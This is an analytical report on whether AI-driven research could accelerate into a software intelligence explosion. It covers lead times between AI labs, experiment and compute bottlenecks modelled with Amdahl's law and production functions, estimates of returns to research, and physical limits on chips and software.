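Followers can also copy a finished model by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The Epoch AI post gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. A recent case is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, argues that distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly explains part of Kimi K3's success but nowhere near all of it. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who also thinks distillation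 alone cannot explain the results. Moonshot has only about 300 employees, so a small group can still do important research of its own.

Leading companies now publish less of what they learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, some valuable methods have not yet spread. Rivals also can't distil a model they have no access to.

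### How far behind the followers are

The leading companies had similarly capable models in October 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169, and Google's best scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A single release can therefore raise a company's top score by more than the three points that separated these companies in October.

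Most estimates of how far followers lag are for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. At that rate of 2 points a month, Google's 3-point gap in October amounted to about six weeks.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

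How far open models trail the leading ones depends heavily on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay in cybersecurity than Epoch AI's general average. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the private tests may better measure how far behind the open models were.

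A clear trend is also hard to find. yaroslavvb calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the gap fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, so the starting point of any trend depends on which model and index one chooses.

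These gaps compare release dates and not the dates on which companies finished their models. The correction is

true gap = public gap + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If a leader holds a model back for six months and a follower holds back a comparable model for one, a three-month gap between their releases means the leader was actually eight months ahead. If both wait equally long, the gap between releases matches the true gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when METR published its assessment. Followers may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know less about them.

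### A lead in months and what it is worth

If two AI projects have the same resources, and each one's speed depends only on how good its own AI already is, the follower repeats the leader's progress a fixed number of months later. As both accelerate, the gap in capability grows even though the gap in months stays the same.

In the table, the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before it. The follower starts three months after the leader.

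| Months since the leader began | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A lead measured in months can grow only if the leader has something the follower will still lack when it reaches the same level, such as more computing power or methods that stay secret. Copying shortens the lead, and AI could speed up copying as well as discovery.

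METR's estimate indicates how quickly a lead could grow if only one company accelerated. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In a single year, rivals who kept to the old pace would have fallen behind by another 0.9 years of progress at that pace. The gaps between publicly released models have not grown nearly that much. Rivals have probably accelerated or copied as well, although unreleased models could hide part of a growing lead. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included.

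A shorter lead can also represent more progress than a longer one used to. thezvi says the gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag contains as much progress as 177 days did before October 2025. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 times gives about 140 to 260 days, compared with DeepSeek-R1's lag of 130. The closed models' lead may therefore have shrunk in months but grown in capability, unless the public models have improved more slowly than Anthropic's internal ones.

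## How experiments and other slow steps limit a fast thinker

A project whose AI thinks much faster than its rivals' may gain little if it has to wait just as long for each experiment. *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* describes a data centre full of Nobel laureates in this position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about his "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed. But he too has asked what else would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, tries to answer that question with a model.

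### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a project takes 20 months, half of it spent thinking and half running experiments. If thinking becomes instantaneous, the project still takes ten months, so it finishes only twice as fast. If thinking had taken up 90% of the time, the project would finish in two months, or ten times as fast. In general, if thinking takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

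speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives a program's overall speedup when only part of it runs faster. The same calculation applies to a project in which only the thinking gets faster, and most of the gain comes from the first increases in thinking speed. If thinking takes half of the project's time, a tenfold faster thinker makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and a hundredfold faster one makes it 1.98 times as fast.

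*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to aviation, where airlines must retrain pilots and replace expensive fleets before they can use a new design. If AI could remove 30% of the delay, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. The 30% is a guess, and such shares are hard to measure because people often think while an experiment runs. For example, a chemist who plans the next test during the current one saves no time by planning faster.

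Amdahl's law also assumes that the fast thinker runs the same experiments as the slow one. Intelligence may greatly reduce the number of tests needed, even if it does little to shorten each one. If the ten months of experiments were ten one-month tests and a better thinker needed only four of them, the project would take four months instead of 20.

### Weak links

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same reasoning to whole economies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, they argue that growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve". Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but power plants improved only modestly, and economic growth did not speed up. Aghion and colleagues expect two obstacles to remain even if AI automated every task. Good ideas could still be scarce, because getting better at finding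 them does not increase how many there are to find, and natural laws would still limit processes such as turning heat into work.

Charles Jones calls the essential tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, partly because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. In the simulations in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026)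 attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

The usual formula for such bottlenecks is the constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, it can be written as

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the amount of thinking, each set to 1 at the start. The weight α measures how much computing matters compared with thinking. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily computing and thinking can replace each other. When ρ is negative, progress needs both. With ρ = −1 and equal weights, the formula is Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking.

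If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink to zero. The pace of progress then approaches a maximum of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this is

(1/2)^(−5) = 2^5 = 32

So even with unlimited thinking, progress would be at most 32 times as fast. The table shows the pace for other values of ρ, again with equal weights and fixed computing power.

| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
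|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula and treats the weights as less important than ρ, but they strongly affect the maximum. With ρ = −0.2, lowering the weight on computing from a half to a quarter raises the maximum from 32 to 1,024, and raising it to three-quarters cuts the maximum to about 4.

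Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used −0.4, from American manufacturing, which implies a maximum of about 6. Forethought gives good reasons not to rely on such figures. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an AI company might increase its thinking a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. However, Forethought's own preferred range of −0.2 to 0 relies on AI researchers' opinions about what unlimited thinkers could do with today's chips, not on better measurements.

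The best estimates from research itself are less favourable to the fast thinker. Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with a typical value of about −1. But they compared teams of different people, so their result may not carry over to teams of people and machines.

Jones uses a value of −1 to calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, which account for about a third of research spending. Progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the burden makes research 1.5 times as fast, and moving the money saved to the remaining tasks multiplies its speed by 1.5 again. If AI could improve only half of those machine tasks, because the rest involve equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast.

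The gains become much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. With infinitely good machines, taking over a quarter of the human tasks would make progress 4 times as fast, half would make it 9 times as fast, and 90% would make it 225 times as fast. An AI system that can do most research tasks well would therefore speed up progress more than one that is brilliant at a few. Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which vastly improved one step of drug research but did not speed up the whole process very much.

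These figures measure progress per dollar. They may overstate the speed of progress in calendar time, because saving money on thinking does not shorten a year-long trial.

### Rentosertib

In drug development, much of a project can remain slow even after AI has shortened one stage. Rentosertib, for example, is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within a few years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the molecule.

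According to Insilico Medicine (2026), companies normally take 2.5 to 4 years to reach a candidate ready for the safety tests that come before human trials, while its own programmes take 12 to 18 months on average. After that, its chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov says, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that the company identified TNIK at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, nearly 11 years later.

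If AI saved the usual one to three years on rentosertib, the project would have taken about 12 to 14 years without it, so AI made it 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Designing the molecule instantly would have saved only another 12 to 18 months. But AI's main benefit may have been the choice of target, since nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis and chemists working without AI might never have tried it.

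The drug has already passed a small trial. Researchers gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average by the end, while those on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but a short trial with so few patients cannot show whether the benefit lasts.

Insilico Medicine (2026) dosed the first patient in the larger Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The trial will compare how quickly 320 patients lose lung capacity over 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if things go well.

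Only one of those four years is an unavoidable wait for the patients' lungs to change. On the schedule Proffitt reports, doctors will enrol the last patient in November 2028, 26 months after the first. That patient's treatment takes another year, and analysis, paperwork and regulatory review take about ten months. Each of the 47 hospitals has to find only about seven patients, or one every four months. If doctors could enrol everyone in the first month, the four years would shrink to about two. More hospitals or better ways to find patients could save more time than a faster way to design molecules.

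Earlier stages of biology have similar delays. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists mouse colonies that take months to breed, waiting lists for shared equipment, and ethics and data agreements that also take months. A model that reads faster would not shorten the breeding time, but institutions could shorten the queues and approvals.

### Experiments in AI research

AI research avoids most of these delays because computers can run the tests. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) contrasts AI research with drug and chip development, which requires testing physical products. But AI experiments still need computing power, and a company has a limited number of chips.

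Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage rise in computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and it equals 1/(1 − ρ). Progress has a maximum pace if σ is below 1, but not if σ is above 1, because thinking can then replace computing.

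Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. In the first, which measured experiments by total computing power, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing. In the second, which counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

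The answers differ because computing became cheaper while the largest models grew much larger. Suppose wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, the largest models need 1,000 times as many calculations, and the company spends a growing share of its budget on computing. A full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much. If we count calculations, the company is spending a larger share on something that has become cheaper, as we would expect if computing can replace labour. If we count full-size experiments, it is spending a larger share on something that has become more expensive, as we would expect if it cannot do without them.

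Each version has a serious weakness. If total computing power were the right measure, adjusting for the size of a company's models should not have changed the estimate, but the adjustment changed it completely. The version based on large experiments relies on very little data. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI's research computing cost a third as much as its training runs in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The data also come from before AI systems did much of the research.

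Forethought gives some historical evidence that large experiments are not essential. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer experiments at close to full size. If such experiments had been a strict bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly, but they did not. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. How much this helps in the long run depends on the returns to AI software research.

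### Ways to wait less

Choosing experiments better could plausibly save time, and some evidence suggests that AI can do it. Insilico Medicine reports making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. This is the company's own account, and it covers a stage that was not the main delay. For AI research, the evidence is mostly opinion. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as their company's best. The median guess was six times.

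Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold predicts in minutes protein shapes that might take a laboratory months to determine, but it was trained on shapes that laboratories had already measured. American weapons scientists have maintained the country's nuclear arsenal without test explosions since 1992, using simulations, smaller experiments and data from over 1,000 earlier tests. Both successes depended on a large stock of past results. Nobody has shown that a simulation can replace a trial like rentosertib's, where researchers do not yet understand the disease well enough to predict the outcome.

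Smaller or shorter tests also work in some cases. In the 1990s, American regulators began to accept the amount of HIV in a patient's blood as evidence that a drug worked, so companies no longer had to wait to see who fell ill or died. But a quick test can mislead. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives, until a large trial in 1989 found that two of the drugs increased deaths. AI researchers face a milder version of this problem. The advantage of Transformers over older language models grew with the amount of computing, so a single small test would have greatly underestimated it.

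Running tests in parallel saves time but requires more tests. Suppose engineers want to find the temperature at which a part fails, there are 1,024 possibilities, and each test takes a year. If they test one part at a time and halve the range with each result, they need ten tests and ten years. If they run 31 tests at once each year, they need 62 tests and two years. To finish in one year, they need 1,023 tests. An agent that can afford many tests can therefore get an answer much sooner, but never in less time than one test takes.

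Automated laboratories speed up such searches by working around the clock. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials and is installing a furnace that will track chemical reactions moment by moment. Until now, its researchers have seen only what went in and what came out, so with the furnace they should learn more from each experiment, though its effect on the pace of discovery is not yet known.

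The strongest evidence that people can shorten physical testing comes from the covid vaccines. Moderna settled on its design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. Governments paid for factories before the trial results were known, companies overlapped stages of testing, and the virus spread so fast that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers produced results quickly. Even so, testing and production took nearly all of the 11 months, so a faster designer would have saved almost no time.

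Forethought also suggests that very capable AI systems could reorganise research around whatever resources are plentiful. Economists generally find that labour and capital replace each other more easily over long periods, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working. AI systems might make such changes in days or weeks instead of decades, but this is conjecture. In the extreme case, enough AI thinkers could work through a neural network's calculations in their heads, though Forethought considers this infeasible in practice.

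A fast thinker would spend little time waiting in fields that need few experiments. The AI results in mathematics in 2026 are direct evidence that it can advance quickly when it can check its own answers. A single agent could concentrate on such fields, but it would still have to build and test something to turn a theorem into a better engine or drug.

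## Whether automated research can outrun rising difficulty

Unlike a new drug or engine, the product of AI research can do the next round of research. If a new version of an AI program needs half as much computing, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and every copy can do research. Each advance then leaves less to find but adds researchers. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

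### The condition for acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling.

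The general rule follows from Jones's growth equation, in which the growth rate of A (here the software's efficiency) is L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of chips and AI systems doing all the research, research effort L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same as

r = λ/β > 1

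Here r, the returns to research, is the number of times the technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, this factor is about 1.35 when r = 0.7 and about 0.82 when r = 1.4. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a month.

| Months needed | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
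| First doubling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second doubling | 1.35 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.3 | 1 | 0.45 |
| First five doublings together | 9.9 | 5 | 3.5 |
| First ten doublings together | 53 | 10 | 4.8 |

When r = 1.4, the doubling times add up to no more than 5.6 months, so the calculation gives infinite efficiency by then. This cannot happen, so r would have to fall first. When r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, but the software still becomes 32 times as efficient in the first ten months. An AI developer could therefore advance very quickly for a while without meeting the condition.

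The value of r determines whether progress accelerates but not how sharply. If AI systems duplicate so much of each other's work that λ = 0.5, then r = 1.4 implies a β of about 0.36. Each doubling then takes 0.91 times as long as the last, and the doubling times add up to 10.6 months instead of 5.6.

### Estimates from past research

With λ = 1, r is 1/β, so Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips gives an r of 5, while a β of 3.4 for the American economy gives an r of only about 0.3. Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, yet they pass the test easily, because the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times. Progress in chips did not accelerate, because the number of chip researchers did not grow in proportion to the number of transistors.

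Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for several kinds of software. Forethought reports their central estimates.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to current AI, but its estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures the computing needed to train a system, while the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the computing needed to run a trained system. The human researchers also had more computing power every year, which may explain some of the gains.

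Forethought adjusts the estimates to account for some of these problems. It suggests r could be up to twice as high because better training combines with other improvements, such as faster ways to run a finished model, and perhaps twice as high again because new abilities matter as well as efficiency. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which Forethought lowers to 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed number of chips. These adjustments are reasonable guesses, but they are as large as the differences they are meant to resolve.

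In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for Epoch AI, first using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. But paper counts are a poor measure of language model research, which consists largely of training models inside companies.

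They therefore also described a calculation from OpenAI's own inputs. If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put the continuous growth rate of efficiency at 1.1 a year, which means that it triples. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85, and computing made up about two-thirds of research costs. Weighting the two inputs by cost gives

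r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is so close to 1 that small errors in the data would change the answer. One likely error is that it leaves out university research, which OpenAI also draws on and where effort has probably grown more slowly. Including that effort would lower the denominator and raise r.

The numerator, the growth rate of software efficiency, is even less certain. Ho later argued, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that software efficiency was improving about tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that rate in the same calculation raises r to 2.0, and Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold gives values from 0.6 to 3.4.

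### Holding the chips fixed

These estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, but AI systems on a fixed number of chips can add labour without adding computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a formula in which effort is computing power raised to the power 2/3, times labour to the power 1/3. Doubling labour alone then raises effort by only 26%. The relevant value of r falls to a third of the original, which puts all of their estimates below 1. Even the estimate of 2.0, based on tenfold progress, falls to about 0.67.

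That treatment may be too harsh, because better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If doubling the software's efficiency let researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, effort would double and the threshold for r would return to 1. If the number of useful experiments rose only with the square root of efficiency, the threshold would be 1.5. If researchers could learn only from experiments that used all their chips for months, better software would not increase the number of experiments, and the threshold would be 3. Nobody has measured which case is closest to reality, and Whitfill and Wu's contradictory results on whether labour can replace computing do not settle it.

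Past software gains may also have come more from growing computing power than from research, since the advantage of Transformers grew with the size of the training run. If computing power stopped growing, that source of progress would end. Ho leans against a software-driven explosion because of this, but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year.

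Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing data will add little, so they propose experiments instead. A company could randomly give some research teams more computing power than others and compare how much each team improves the software. This would directly measure the effect of computing power, but only a few companies could afford to do it at the scale of the largest models.

Better software also can't help with research until developers have trained the next model. Forethought argues that the time this takes would postpone an explosion more than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) into the new model. But they would have to give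 up some capability for speed in every generation.

### Two feedback loops

The r condition assumes that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of effective researchers. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with quantities that AI companies could measure. Their model has two feedback loops. In the first, the software's current efficiency directly affects how easy it is to improve further. In the second, which is the core loop, more efficient software produces more capable AI, which helps improve the software.

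The strength of a loop is the product of its links' elasticities (the percentage rise in one quantity for each 1% rise in another). With human staff and chips held constant, progress accelerates if

strength of the first loop + strength of the core loop > 1

In Jones's equation, the strength of the first loop is 1 − β, so progress accelerates only if the core loop is stronger than β. Suppose β = 0.8, which makes the first loop 0.2. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability adds 1.2% to the rate at which researchers improve the software, the core loop is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The total is 0.8, so progress slows. If that 1.2% were 1.8%, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. In the simpler model, where research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, the strength of the core loop is λ and the condition is again r > 1.

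To apply this to real models, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They take r to be 1, since software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Across past models, doubling the computing used in training went with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. When r = 1, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much research effort as the last. Those 4.5 points must therefore double research productivity for progress to keep its pace, so each point must add about

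ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.15

or 15%. Anything above that would make progress accelerate.

They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

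ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. Even an accurate survey of engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs computing power. The survey and the gain in points also refer to different Claude models.

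The threshold of 15% is no more secure, because it depends on r being 1. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year while research effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimate of 9%. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower r and raise the threshold again. The calculation helps show what companies need to measure, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself.

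Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which produced models too weak to be much use. An average over 16 points could hide such a change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced all of the fourfold gain, each recent point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. They also cite evidence that AI is getting better at choosing the next step in research. In one comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

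Other evidence suggests that AI agents doing research also run into diminishing returns. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The curve of the agents' gains, published in July 2026, is based on a single run, and newer models may get further.

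AI could also speed up research for only a short time. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two processes that a training run needs, progress will soon depend on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts and expect them to be common, because AI is better at some parts of research than others. They also think AI could get much better at problems with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, while improving more slowly at the other work in the economy.

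### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before does not establish that the condition holds, because the condition concerns what would happen with a constant number of staff and chips, and AI companies have been adding both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes this distinction precise in a model with a similar threshold of 1. In that model, a larger research budget speeds up progress without changing whether each gain leads to a larger gain in the next generation. A project can therefore advance quickly while below the threshold, or cross it before anyone notices a change of pace.

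An industry can also cross the threshold when no single company in it would do so alone. Suppose each of two companies has a feedback strength of 0.7 from its own advances and 0.4 from the other's. Neither would accelerate alone, since 0.7 is below 1, but together each has a strength of 1.1, so both accelerate. If one stopped publishing, hiring from its rival and releasing models, the other might drop back below the threshold. A company that kept all its results secret might protect its lead, but it would still need to learn from others to keep accelerating.

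### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" that nobody has given good enough evidence to expect AI to improve itself far beyond human intelligence within months or years. His reasons include rising difficulty, bottlenecks, and physical and financial limits (Harris 2024, *Summary*). He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent.

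Thorstad's main example of rising difficulty is the 18-fold fall in research productivity in chips. It effectively rebuts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that computing capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But chips have an r of about 5, so the same data would imply acceleration if better chips had supplied proportionally more researchers. A fall in research productivity cannot show that feedback will die out unless we also know how much the technology improved.

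Thorstad's point about intelligence is therefore more important, because doubling computing power may not double research ability. He cites findings that exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But a linear gain on a test can still have a large effect. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. The Epoch Capabilities Index is similarly hard to interpret, since it also rises by a roughly constant amount each time computing doubles. We need to know how much research each extra point makes possible, and neither transistor counts nor test scores measure that.

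Thorstad also criticises David Chalmers, another philosopher, who argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one example shows at most that the relationship holds at one level of intelligence. This is a good objection to "always", but feedback only has to stay strong for a limited stretch to produce a large jump. In the case where r = 1.4, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in less than five months.

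In a comment on the summary, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that standard growth models predict accelerating growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most work and the economy can use its output to build more AI. Greater output then pays for more chips as well as better software, a loop that the simple r condition leaves out. Thorstad answered that diminishing returns were only one of his five reasons for doubt that a strong argument would have to overcome, and that he had never called them decisive. He also distinguished an explosion in intelligence from one in economic growth. Matthew Barnett replied that the two belong together because technology drives long-term growth.

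Other commenters thought AI developers could work around bottlenecks. If data ran short, for example, they could use more computing to produce it or invent methods that needed less. Such substitutions have worked before, but each requires extra computing or research. The disputed estimates of computing and labour are meant to show whether they will keep working.

### How far away the ceilings are

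Even with strong feedback, AI must eventually approach a limit on what its chips can do. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillionfold) and chip technology by about six (a millionfold).

Forethought bases its software figure on the human brain, which it assumes performs about 10^24 calculations while a person learns over a lifetime. It guesses that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29. If the calculations are equally useful, people learn with about 100,000 times less computing, so software would have to become five orders of magnitude more efficient to match them. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way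 to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

More than half of the 12 orders of magnitude therefore comes from a judgement about how much better than a brain software could be. The other five depend on how many calculations a brain performs, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten, and on comparing those calculations with a computer's. If the true number for human learning were 10^26, the total would fall by two. Forethought describes the note as rough, and its figure for software, unlike the efficiency limit for solar cells, does not follow from a known law.

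The chip estimate has a firmer basis. Landauer's limit, a result from physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At ordinary temperatures, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought assumes that each calculation erases about ten bits, so a joule could support 3 × 10^19 calculations, compared with about 10^13 on chips at the time. The ratio is

3 × 10^19 / 10^13 = 3 million

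or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Existing chip technology could provide only about two of them. Different assumptions about the precision of each calculation would shift the total somewhat, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed the limit. The estimate also concerns energy alone. A chip near Landauer's limit might be too slow or too expensive to be worth making.

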